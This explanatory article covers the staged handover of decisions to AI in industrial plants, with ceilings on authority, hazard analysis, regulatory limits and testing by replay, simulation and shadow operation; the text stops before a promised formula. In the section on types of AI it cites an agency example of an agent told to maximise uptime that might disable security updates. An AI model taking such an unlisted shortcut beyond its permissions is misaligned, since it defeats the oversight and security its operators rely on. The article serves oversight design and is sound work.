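# Introducing AI into industrial processes step by step and transferring decisions to it

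## How industrial plants are controlled and what can be handed to AI

Factories, refineries, power stations and mines require constant operating decisions, most of them small, such as adding a little heat or slowing a feed. Artificial intelligence (AI), usually a model that learns from a plant's past data, can recommend these decisions to the plant's operators. In some plants it also carries them out. For example, AI controls a polyester plant at the chemical company Covestro's site in Dormagen, according to the trade fair POWTECH TECHNOPHARM (2026).

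An organisation can move from recommendations to automatic action in steps. At each step it hands over a little more *decision authority*, the power to determine what the plant does next, and checks the results before going further. A plant without AI is a useful starting point for seeing what can be handed over, because simple machines already control much of it.

### One measurement, from sensor to valve

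A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises past liquid running down, and the substances that boil most easily collect at the top. The *example column* and its numbers are invented. It runs 8,000 hours a year and normally uses 12.0 tonnes of steam an hour. The operators, who run the plant from a control room, currently choose a new target for its steam flow every five minutes.

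Too much steam makes the vapour in the column rise so fast that it holds up the falling liquid. The column then fills with liquid, which engineers call flooding, and the separation fails. With too little steam, some of the lighter substance stays in the bottom product and spoils it.

A meter in the steam pipe reads the flow. Meters of this kind commonly send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so on a meter with a range of 0 to 20 tonnes an hour, a flow of 12.0 arrives as 13.6 milliamperes. (The scale starts at 4 so that a dead wire does not look like zero flow.) The current goes to a controller, a small program that compares the reading with the *setpoint*, the target value it tries to hold. A common formula for the valve opening $u$ is

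$$u = u_0 + K\left(e + \frac{1}{T}\int e\,dt\right)$$

where $e$ is the setpoint minus the measured flow, $u_0$ is the opening at the start, and $K$ and $T$ are constants that an engineer tunes. Suppose the steam pressure sags and the flow drops to 11.7. The error is now 0.3. The first term opens the valve at once, in proportion to the error, and the integral goes on opening it for as long as any error remains. A little later the flow is back at 12.0 and nobody in the control room has done anything. If the controller repeats this sum once a second, it can adjust the valve 300 times for every setpoint that the operator picks.

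The controller is one small part of the *control system*, the computers that read the plant's sensors and move its valves and motors. Operators work through its screens. Many plants add optimising software above the controllers. It uses a model of the process to predict how the next hour or so would go under different settings, then sends the controllers the setpoints that cost least without breaking any constraint. The example column has no such software, but the technology is decades old, and an AI that chose setpoints would occupy the same position. The AI's model, however, would have learned its behaviour from data, which makes it harder to check.

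The *safety system* is separate from the control system. It has its own sensors, logic and means of shutting off the steam, and it shuts the process down when a dangerous limit is reached, whatever the control system is doing. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, points to recent international standards work on the same arrangement, with non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. But a safety system that shuts off the steam at a dangerous pressure may not prevent a flooded column or a tank of spoiled product, since both can happen well below that pressure. An AI that chooses setpoints therefore also needs *operating limits*, a narrower range of permitted conditions and actions.

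### Where AI enters

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, nine government agencies from seven countries place the uses of AI on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's systems into layers. Sensors and valves form level 0, local controllers level 1, the operators' screens and the supervising control system level 2, and site-wide systems such as the archive of plant data level 3. Business networks make up levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which respond to text with text, typically work in levels 4 and 5.

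In most of the agencies' examples from the lower layers, a model only spots early signs of equipment trouble, forecasts maintenance or gives operators recommendations. Some modern controllers also run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state, which is closer to control.

A model can have four roles in running the example column, each with more control than the last. Suppose the laboratory needs two hours to analyse a sample of the bottom product. In prediction, the model estimates the impurity from the column's temperatures in the meantime, and the operator still makes every decision. If the screen also shows "set steam to 11.8", the model is making a recommendation. If the model writes 11.8 into the flow controller, it chooses the setpoint, but the ordinary controller still moves the valve. In direct control, the model replaces the formula above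 and moves the valve itself.

Direct control removes two protections that setpoint control provides. A person has time to read and object to a setpoint issued every five minutes, but not to a valve movement made every second. An engineer can also cap setpoints with a very simple check and rely on the tested controller underneath to hold them, whereas direct control bypasses that controller.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise plants to limit active control by AI without human involvement, and say AI may be too slow for the strict timing some equipment needs. They also say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can fabricate plausible but false data.

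### Four meanings of responsibility

"The operator is responsible for the steam" can mean that the operator carries out the task, decides what the flow should be, watches for trouble, or answers for the result afterwards. One word was enough when one person working a valve by hand did all four, but automation separates these roles.

Machines took over carrying out long ago. On the example column, the flow controller moves the valve, and that is the only job it took over. Watching can also be handed over by itself. A program that looks for odd patterns can follow the temperatures all night while a person still picks every setpoint. It can also check the operator's entries, for example by flagging a typed 21.0 where the operator surely meant 12.0. Deciding can be handed over while a person still does the carrying out, as when an operator has orders to type in whatever figure the model gives.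 A plant with no data connection from the model to its control system might well run a trial that way.

Jobs with this kind of split existed decades ago. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that, over the preceding fifteen years, a growing number of jobs had left operators with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do, because machines had taken over most of the work.

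*Accountability*, the duty to explain an outcome to those entitled to an explanation and to bear the consequences, does not pass to the machine. Those consequences may include paying for the spoiled product, losing a licence or changing how the plant runs. A program can supply the log used in the explanation, but it has no money or licence to lose, and people chose to install it. If a manager explains a flooded column by saying that the AI chose the setpoint, somebody will ask who let it choose, and the answer has to be a person or a company. Even if a law made the AI itself liable, the AI would need a fund to pay from, and people would have to put money into it, so the duty would return to them.

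CISA and its partners take the same position, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", but they state it as a principle and do not argue for it. Which person or company is legally accountable is a harder question. Accountability can also get lost when the plant and the vendor each believe the other carries it.

### Scales of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer may divide a decision. In the example column, the operator works out the steam flow alone at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if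 the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. At level 8 it informs the operator only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator.

The steps between levels differ in size. At level 5 a change needs the operator's approval, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts just as freely and only reports less to the operator. According to a paper hosted by the STS Roundtable, Sheridan later remarked with some concern that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The same paper objects that a single line of levels can only represent cases where more automation means less human control. The flow controller is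 a counterexample, because an operator who types 12.0 and gets 12.0 has more control over the steam than one who turns the valve by hand.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with four, each running from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the example column as it stands, the meters gather information automatically, the operator does most of the analysis and chooses the setpoint alone, and the controller carries out the choice, so a single average rating would not describe how the column is run. To decide how far to automate each function, Parasuraman et al. first consider how the automation affects human performance, then factors such as its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

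Construction has taken up this approach. TRL's *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, which the British transport research company drew up for construction machinery ("plant"), has separate ratings for observing, understanding, deciding and acting. It adds a separate entry for responsibility and fallback, meaning who takes over when a machine leaves the conditions it can handle. TRL also found that the ten levels are inconsistent, because they are supposed to grade only the choice of an action but from level 5 upwards also include carrying it out.

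The usual reference for process plants is a six-level scale from the engineering company ABB, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. Gamer and Isaksson of ABB described it in an opinion piece. Level 0 has no autonomy, though it may include a lot of low-level automation, such as the example column's controller. At level 1 the system supports decisions. At level 2 it takes control for limited periods when an operator asks it to, like a ship's autopilot with an active captain. At level 3 it takes control in certain situations, while people confirm its proposed solutions or stand by to take over. At level 4 it has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions, with at most a person supervising. Level 5, which Gamer and Isaksson called aspirational, covers all situations, possibly with nobody present.

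They draw the main dividing line between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 the human stays in active control, and from level 3 on the human is passive at most. This line is not entirely clean, because level 3 combines two very different jobs, confirming each solution before anything happens and merely standing by. A person who must confirm each solution is hardly passive, and Sharma and Pursiainen label that role "active".

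*The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke et al., 2020) applied the scale to process plants and showed why a single level cannot describe a whole plant. Engineering and operations may be at different levels. Control-room work, field work with maintenance, and production planning may also differ within operations. The consultancy ARC Advisory Group expects different units in one plant to vary in the same way.

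The conditions under which an AI can do a task matter as much as the task itself. TRL points out that in the car industry's scheme, a shuttle bus that can drive one fixed route and a taxi that can drive anywhere within a city district may both count as level 4. Similarly, an AI may run a column well in steady operation but be useless during start-up, when much of the human work is done. Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* (2020), an opinion article in the trade press, lists start-ups and changes of crude oil or product grade among the jobs that operators handle between automated sequences. The article also put most process companies at level 2 or below, but that estimate is now old, and it never showed which tasks a given company had automated, in which units or under what conditions.

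Gamer and Isaksson want levels so that a company can identify where it is and where it wants to be. Levels still work for that purpose, provided the company applies them to one task at a time.

### Five stages of AI authority

The five *stages* below are ordered by how much authority an AI has over one kind of decision. They are a working summary, not a standard. In *shadow operation*, the AI receives live data and records what it would do, but nobody acts on the record. In *advice*, it makes recommendations to operators, who decide and act. In *approval before action*, it carries out an action only after a person approves it. In *supervised automatic control*, it acts by itself within its operating limits while a person watches and can intervene. In *unsupervised automatic control*, it acts by itself and no person watches continuously.

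| Stage | Who chooses the steam setpoint | Who enters it | If the operator does nothing | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Operator | Operator | Setpoint stays put | 1 |
| Advice | Operator, who sees the AI's suggestion | Operator | Setpoint stays put | 2 to 4 |
| Approval before action | AI proposes, operator accepts | AI | Setpoint stays put | 5 |
| Supervised automatic control | AI | AI | AI changes it | 6 and 7 |
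| Unsupervised automatic control | AI | AI | AI changes it | 8 and 9 |

No stage corresponds to level 10, because even where nobody watches the screen, people have set the operating limits and can switch the AI off. Sharma and Pursiainen call this role "human in command", meaning that people define the goals and limits and the AI works inside them. For the example column, an engineer has to fill this role at every stage, starting by deciding how far from 12.0 the steam may go.

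Two terms describe the two sides of the break in the table's fourth column. Approval before action keeps a *human in the loop*, which Sharma and Pursiainen define as a system that cannot proceed without a person's approval. Supervised automatic control has a *human on the loop*, meaning that the system acts on its own and a person can monitor, interrupt or override it. CISA and its partners also use "human in the loop" for cases where crossing a safety threshold prompts a person to intervene, though under the stricter definition that may be only a human on the loop.

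How much this break matters depends on the number of decisions. One setpoint every five minutes is 12 an hour, 96 in an eight-hour shift and 96,000 in a year of 8,000 hours, and each one governs about a tonne of steam. Under approval before action, an operator has to accept or refuse up to 96 proposals a shift on top of their other work. If the operator walks away, the column stays at its last setpoint, even if that setpoint is wrong. Supervised automatic control doesn't require the operator's approval, so a bad setpoint reaches the column unless somebody notices it.

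Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between such modes, or to run several at once for different functions. The stages work the same way. For example, the AI could control the column's steam setpoint under supervision during steady running and only give advice whenever the feed changes, while operators still handle start-up entirely themselves.

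## Choosing the first task and setting the limit of AI authority

Each stage applies to one decision at a time, so an organisation has to know which decisions it makes before it can hand any of them over. It also needs a *ceiling* for each decision, which is the highest stage that decision may ever reach.

Engineers should set the limit of the AI's authority before the first trial. After a year of good recommendations, somebody will propose giving the AI more authority, but the record of that year will consist almost entirely of ordinary days, with very little about the rare event that makes the decision dangerous. Engineers should therefore base the limit on the consequences of an error and reconsider it only when the plant itself changes, for instance when a new instrument reveals errors that used to stay hidden.

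### Listing and grading the decisions

Most of the list of decisions comes from operating procedures and shift logs. The rest comes from observing a few shifts in the control room, since operators make some decisions that nobody wrote down. Each entry should name the conditions it covers. For example, a mistake in choosing the steam setpoint has different results during steady running than while the column is heating up. A workable rule is to split an entry whenever its parts would get different grades.

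People who know the process then answer four questions about each entry. What is the worst a wrong choice could cause? Can the plant undo the choice? How much time is there to correct it before it causes harm? Would anyone notice the mistake in that time?

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies similarly recommend classifying an AI agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The four questions deliberately leave out likelihood because, before any testing, an estimate of how often the AI will go wrong is a guess, and a low enough guess can justify any ceiling. Error rates matter later, when the plant decides whether to move up a stage within the ceiling.

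It is easy to overestimate how well people will notice an AI's errors. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A drug manufacturer's AI tool graded the risk of production incidents, and the quality team approved each grade. The tool graded every incident at one packaging site as medium or low risk, though some should have been high. Its model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, so it relied on words such as "sterile" that were missing from the packaging site's incidents. Each grade looked plausible by itself, and reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared a few months of results. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the same thing could happen wherever a person checks outputs one at a time and the errors are all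 in the same direction.

The plant should also ask whether the decision needs AI. CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established capability would do before they pursue a newer and more complex one, and ASD's ACSC adds the option of dropping a low-value task. For the steam on the example column, the obvious alternative is a rule that keeps steam in proportion to feed. The column uses 96,000 tonnes of steam a year. If the rule would save 2% of that and an AI 3%, the rule would save 1,920 tonnes and the AI 2,880. The value of the extra 960 tonnes has to cover the cost of the model, its testing and the people who maintain it.

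The table shows grades for four decisions on the example column. The reboiler in the first row is the heat exchanger where steam boils the liquid, and it slowly clogs with deposits.

| Decision | Worst consequence | Can the plant undo it? | Time to correct | Would anyone notice? | Simpler automation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date for cleaning the reboiler | Unplanned stop | Yes, until work starts | Weeks | A late date, yes; an early one, hardly ever | Fixed interval | Approval before action |
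| Steam setpoint in steady running | Flooded column, spoiled product | Column yes, product only by reprocessing | Minutes | Flooding soon, impurity after two hours or more | Proportional rule, optimising software | Supervised automatic control |
| Start-up sequence | Damaged equipment, dangerous pressure | Partly | Minutes | Usually, with operators watching | Fixed sequence with checks between steps | Advice |
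| Emergency shutdown | Rupture, fire, deaths | No | Seconds | Too late | The safety system | No AI authority |

The cleaning date is the least dangerous entry, yet it does not get the highest limit on AI authority. A planner has to approve it perhaps twice a year, so automatic scheduling would save only a few minutes. Cleaning too early is also an almost undetectable error, because no one learns how much longer the reboiler would have lasted. CISA and its partners name a similar risk, premature replacement, in an invented example about an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Their example sets measures of success in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The inspection date for a relief valve would need its own row and a lower limit, since safety depends on that valve.

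Approving up to 96 steam setpoint proposals a shift is a real burden, which is the main argument for giving the AI more authority over this task. The limit stops short of unsupervised control because laboratory results take two hours. If the AI gives the column too little steam, it can issue 24 more setpoints before a result comes back. An instrument that measured the impurity continuously would be a good reason to reconsider this limit.

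Start-ups are so rare that a model has very little to learn from. At four a year, five years of records contain only twenty. A fixed program already handles the order of the steps well. For example, it can keep the steam shut off until cooling water is flowing through the condenser, where the top vapour turns back into liquid. An AI could still advise on how long to hold each step.

Emergency shutdown belongs to the safety system, and the AI should have no way to delay or block it. Warning operators earlier is a separate decision with its own row. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Russ Ford (2026) reports that an assistant from his company, the automation supplier Honeywell, predicted potential alarm incidents up to ten minutes ahead at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery. Ten minutes gives operators considerable time to respond, and the safety system remains in place if the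 warning is wrong.

Of these four, the steam setpoint in steady running is the best first task. Its errors are mostly recoverable, the savings can be metered, and the plant makes 96,000 such decisions a year. Neighbouring decisions resemble each other, so they provide far fewer than 96,000 separate tests. A plant that only wants advice could reasonably start with the cleaning date, but that task is a poor route to automatic control because ten years would produce only twenty results to judge.

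### Working through one unsafe action

The column of worst consequences will include only those that the people filling it in can imagine. Hazard studies often start from a failed part, such as a stopped pump or a stuck valve, but an AI can also do harm while every part works, by choosing the wrong action for the situation. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers both wrong actions and failed parts. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend STPA for AI agents because security risks in these systems often come from interactions between components.

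In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are plant states that could lead to those losses. For the example column, spoiled product and damaged equipment are losses, and flooding is a hazard. In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. Here the AI sends setpoints to the flow controller, the controller moves the valve, and temperature and pressure readings go back to the AI. The operator can override the AI, and the safety system can shut off the steam regardless of what either of them does.

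Next they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four patterns to try. For the command "raise the steam setpoint" they might produce this:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The feed contains more of the lighter substance, the AI leaves the steam alone, and the bottom product spoils |
| Given when it does harm | The AI raises the steam while the column is close to flooding |
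| Wrong time or order | The AI raises the steam before the condenser has cooling water |
| Too long or too short | The AI goes on raising the steam after the bottom product is clean again |

The last step is to work out why the controller would do this, for example why it would raise steam when a column is close to flooding. When a column starts to flood, the separation gets worse and more of the lighter substance can end up in the bottom product. The AI estimates this impurity from the temperatures. In its training data, impurity nearly always meant too little steam, because operators had kept the column well away from flooding. The AI therefore adds steam, which worsens the flooding and raises the estimated impurity, so the AI adds more.

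Suppose a change in the feed causes the column to flood at its usual steam flow of 12.0 tonnes an hour, and the AI raises the steam setpoint by 0.2 every five minutes. Ten minutes after the first move, the setpoint is 12.6. None of the three moves looks alarming. An operator who sees impurity rising and the AI adding steam has good reason to agree, so requiring approval before each move might not have prevented this either. The sensors read correctly throughout, and the flow controller holds each setpoint exactly.

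This changes the grading, because the table gives the operator minutes to correct a bad setpoint on the assumption that the column stays roughly where the mistake put it. Here the AI's next moves make the mistake bigger, so the operator has less time than the team thought. The AI must also not raise the steam while the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the column is above a certain value, since that difference climbs as liquid builds up. A simple check outside the AI can enforce this. If the column has no gauge for the pressure difference, the AI should only advise on the steam setpoint until one is installed.

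The analysts should then ask what could make the check fail, such as a blocked gauge line that makes the pressure difference look small. STPA does not provide probabilities. It also does not guarantee a complete list of scenarios, since a team that had never heard of flooding would probably have missed this scenario.

### Cautious guidance and the case for automatic control

Supervised automatic control of the steam does not fit easily with the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, because a supervisor who can only intervene is not strictly in the loop. However, the guidance advises limiting such control without banning it, and the agencies clearly expect some AI to act. They ask for thresholds at which a plant falls back to non-AI control, and for points at which a person must get involved because of a reading from another sensor. A plant that hands over one setpoint within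 a narrow range and documents its reasons can argue that it has followed the advice. It could not argue this if it let a language model make safety decisions, which the agencies almost rule out.

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter but narrower in scope. It mainly concerns *language-model agents*, software in which a large language model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out, and it addresses office and business IT more than plant equipment. The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and autonomy gradually and loses some after failures. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The two recommendations are compatible if an agent gains autonomy only within those tasks. On the example column, an agent could collect maintenance records or draft the shift report, but it would have no control over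 the steam.

Ford makes the industry's case for giving AI a larger role. He thinks the technology can already act, and that the open question is how much authority operators will give it. He argues that another alert or dashboard only clutters the control room if it does not improve the operation. He would start with warnings and recommendations and let the AI take on more within clear boundaries, with each step providing evidence for the next. He cites a pilot at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais as the furthest step so far. There, a Honeywell agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight.

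Honeywell sells these systems, and Ford gives no count of the pilot's errors or interventions. Still, he and the agencies agree on a lot, including gradual steps, explicit limits and a way for people or existing automation to take precedence. They disagree about how much authority a good record can justify. Ford argues that repeated performance under real conditions builds the confidence to extend authority. That works for the steam setpoint, where there are thousands of ordinary cases and the plant can recover from most errors. It works much less well for abnormal situations, which are rare and differ from one another, so ten successes may be little evidence that the AI will handle the next situation correctly. A ceiling on authority keeps the useful part of Ford's argument, because performance still determines how quickly a task moves up, though not how far.

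### Why the type of AI matters

Two AIs that choose the same setpoint can need different limits on their authority, because engineers may learn more from testing one than the other. A *static* model stops learning before it goes into service, and a *deterministic* one always gives the same output for the same input. If a model is both, engineers can run last year's data through it and get exactly the answers it would give in the plant from the same inputs. When it makes a mistake, they can reproduce it, correct it and run the whole test again.

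A model that keeps learning in service loses this advantage, since the model running in March may be rather different from the one the plant tested in January. *Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and reward, usually in a simulator first. It avoids this problem if engineers freeze the controller after training, and they can then treat it like any other static model.

CISA and its partners point out that language models can give different answers to the same question because developers usually build in some randomness. Reducing the randomness makes testing easier, but the model can still output a made-up reading.

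Grading decisions is harder with AI agents, because it assumes that someone can list the decisions. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. No one would have listed that decision. An agent with access to a plant's alarm settings could find similar shortcuts. An agent's limit of authority therefore has to cover every tool and permission it has. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

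However, a repeatable model can still be inaccurate. The model that flooded the example column could be static and deterministic, and it would still flood the column every time.

### Ceilings from regulators

In some industries, a plant cannot freely choose how much authority to give AI. The clearest proposal for such limits concerns medicines. In 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for inspectors of medicine manufacturing, published *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. It would permit only static, deterministic models in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It explicitly excludes generative AI and language models from these applications. Companies could use them in non-critical applications if qualified staff are responsible for checking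 that the outputs are suitable.

This limit applies to the type of model, and the draft does not require a person to approve each output. If the example column purified an active ingredient, a frozen model could in principle choose the steam setpoint, but a language model could not. The frozen model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the plant would need to measure how well its operators do the job today. A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but then PIC/S expects it to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process.

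The final version of Annex 22 may drop the draft's exclusion of language models. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and, at a meeting in February, said it expected a final text by the end of the year. Industry associations there asked for language models to be allowed in critical applications under a strong risk-based framework, and the regulators took no position. For a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, the agency asked experts whether guardrails could reliably contain fabricated data and wrong recommendations, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026). Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

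*FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a manufacturer that had used AI to produce specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. For the work it covers, this requirement rules out any of the five stages above approval before action. It is still unclear how thorough the review must be, and National Law Review notes that reviewing every output reduces the time AI is supposed to save.

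The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 outlines four "notional" levels of AI autonomy above a plant with no AI, but it does not set a maximum. At level 1, the AI supports work that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At level 2, its recommendations could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At level 3, the AI decides and acts under human supervision, and at level 4 it does so without human intervention. Levels 1 and 2 would both count as advice among the five stages, but they differ in what an error could affect. The commission expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny, and including level 4 does not mean that it would license a reactor to run that way.

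## Testing AI without letting it act: simulation, shadow operation and advice

Before an AI controls anything in a plant, engineers can test it on old data, in a simulator and on a test rig, then move on to shadow operation and advice, the first two stages. They test in this order because a fault found in old data takes an afternoon to deal with, while one found in the control room may ruin a tank of product. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same order for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, starting with offline data and simulators, followed by shadow operation and then a limited live trial.

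| Test | What goes in | What engineers measure | What stops the trial | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Archived data the model has never seen | Forecast errors, proposals outside the operating limits | Forecasts no better than the present method | What a different action would have done |
| Simulator | Invented conditions, including faults | Steam use, impurity and flooding with the AI in control | Flooding that the AI causes or worsens | Anything the simulator leaves out |
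| Hardware test rig | The real software and control hardware, with a simulated or small physical plant | Response times, return to ordinary control | A failed return to ordinary control | How the full-size plant behaves |
| Shadow operation | Live plant data | Forecast errors, disagreements with operators | Missing inputs, proposals that break a limit | What the AI's proposals would have done |
| Advice | Live data, with recommendations on the operators' screen | Steam use and product quality with and without recommendations | Worse results with recommendations than without | How the AI would do if nobody filtered its proposals |

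Engineers should write down the stopping conditions before each test, because after months of work it is easy to find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

### Old data, simulators and test rigs

In a replay, engineers feed the model last year's records in the order they arrived and compare its forecasts with what happened next. The main risk is giving the model information that was not yet available at the time of the forecast. Suppose an operator on the example column takes a sample at 08:00, the laboratory reports the impurity at 10:00, and the archive files the result under 08:00. If the replay relies on the archive's timestamp, the model gets the result two hours before anyone in the plant had it, so it performs very well in the test but fails in service. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running models in hospitals, warns of a similar mistake, in which researchers select test patients by criteria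 that nobody could have known at the time of the prediction.

Testing on randomly chosen rows also makes a model look better than it is, because most five-minute records have a nearly identical neighbour in the training data. Holding out whole months for testing is safer.

Replaying archived data tests a model's forecasts well but is a poor test of the actions it proposes. If the operator chose 12.0 tonnes an hour and the model proposes 11.8, the archive contains only what followed 12.0. A simulator can estimate what would have followed 11.8. It also lets engineers stage flooding, stuck valves and failed meters, which are rare in the archive. But the simulator has to be accurate, and a plant may not have one. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) names process automation among the fields where simulation models do not exist or differ greatly from reality.

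*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. The paper examines a controller for a research factory's heating network, which has a boiler, heat storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The controller learned in a simulator that engineers had calibrated with real measurements. In a two-day check, the simulator's totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

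Over 90 simulated days, the AI ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 18% less than the 8.8 cents for the existing rule-based controller. That saving did not appear in three days on the real network, where the cost was 8.6 cents with the AI and 8.3 with the rule-based controller. The shortfall below the target temperature was also larger with the AI, at 3.5 degrees compared with 1.1. The cost difference may mean little, because the trial was short and the two real runs started from different conditions, but the larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain that way.

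A possible reason is that the two-day check compared energy totals. A simulator can reproduce these accurately and still wrongly predict how the plant responds to a controller that behaves unusually. This controller kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never ran the second gas-fired unit. It did both in the simulation and in the real factory, so the simulator correctly predicted what the AI would do but not how well it would work. An engineer who reviewed the simulated run could have questioned the pattern before anyone connected the AI to the factory.

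That factory is a test rig, with real equipment but no customers waiting for the product. A cheaper rig connects the plant's real control hardware to a simulated column. Either kind can reveal faults in timing, wiring and the handover to the *fallback controller*. This is the simpler, proven controller that takes over when somebody switches off the AI or the system rejects its output. In the research factory, the rule-based controller took over whenever a storage temperature left the range of 45 to 85 °C during production. For the example column, engineers could unplug the AI computer's network cable or freeze one pressure reading, and check what happens to the steam. A rig can't reproduce the quirks of a particular full-size column. Lademann and colleagues also expect further technical and organisational difficulties in a working factory.

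### Shadow operation and the missing outcome

Shadow operation tests the model on the data the plant produces today, which can reveal failures that were missed in development. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. In development it scored 0.90 on a common measure, meaning that, given one affected and one unaffected infant, it would rank the affected one higher 90% of the time. In the silent trial its score fell to 0.50, no better than chance.

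The researchers found that the infants' ages, the share of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. In a plant, a replaced flow meter or a new feed supplier could worsen a model's performance in a similar way.

Shadow operation also produces a list of disagreements between the AI and the operators. Someone has to investigate these before counting them as AI errors, because the operator may be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and people extracted quality data from hospital records. Nearly half of the discrepancies were due to human error.

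There is no agreed way to run such a trial, at least in medicine. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no clear guidelines and huge variation in how hospitals conduct silent trials. A later review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also describes the practice as not yet standardised. A vendor's statement that its AI "passed shadow operation" therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the criteria.

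The biggest weakness of shadow operation is that it does not show what the AI's action would have done, because the plant follows the operator's action. Suppose the operator sets the steam to 12.0 tonnes an hour, the AI logs 11.8, and the laboratory later finds the product clean. This result shows that 12.0 worked, but not whether 11.8 would have saved 0.2 tonnes an hour or spoiled the product.

The problem is worse with a sequence of decisions. In the flooding scenario from the hazard analysis, the AI keeps raising the steam by 0.2. In shadow operation, an operator who recognises the flooding cuts the steam to 11.5. The AI's next proposal starts from that value, so the log shows 11.7. The operator holds the steam at 11.5 and the column recovers. The runaway never happens, and the engineers find only a few disagreements of 0.2 in the log.

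### Estimating what the AI's action would have done

One way to fill the gap is to simulate the AI's action, starting from the plant's recorded state at the moment of disagreement. The self-driving car company Waymo used this method when its cars still had trained drivers behind the wheel. Whenever a driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of this supervised driving in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. In more than 99.9% of the takeovers, the simulated car touched nothing. Even so, 29 of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the data happened only in simulation.

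The method assumes that the simulator stays accurate for as long as it runs, and that everything else would have behaved as recorded or in a way engineers can model. For example, if the simulated car brakes where the person kept driving, the recorded car behind hits it. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo replaces the recording with a model of human reactions. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive", and their simulations last only seconds. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits its version to about the first second after the change, before other drivers have had time to respond.

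A column reacts much more slowly than traffic, so its simulation might have to cover an hour or more. In that time, the operator of the next unit could notice the change and respond. Engineers can at least check the simulator by first running it with the operator's real setpoint of 12.0. If the simulated impurity differs from the laboratory's figure by 0.1 percentage points, they can't trust the simulator to predict a difference of 0.05 points between setpoints of 12.0 and 11.8.

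*Off-policy evaluation* does not need a simulator. It estimates how one way of making decisions would perform from records made under another. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the basic formula:

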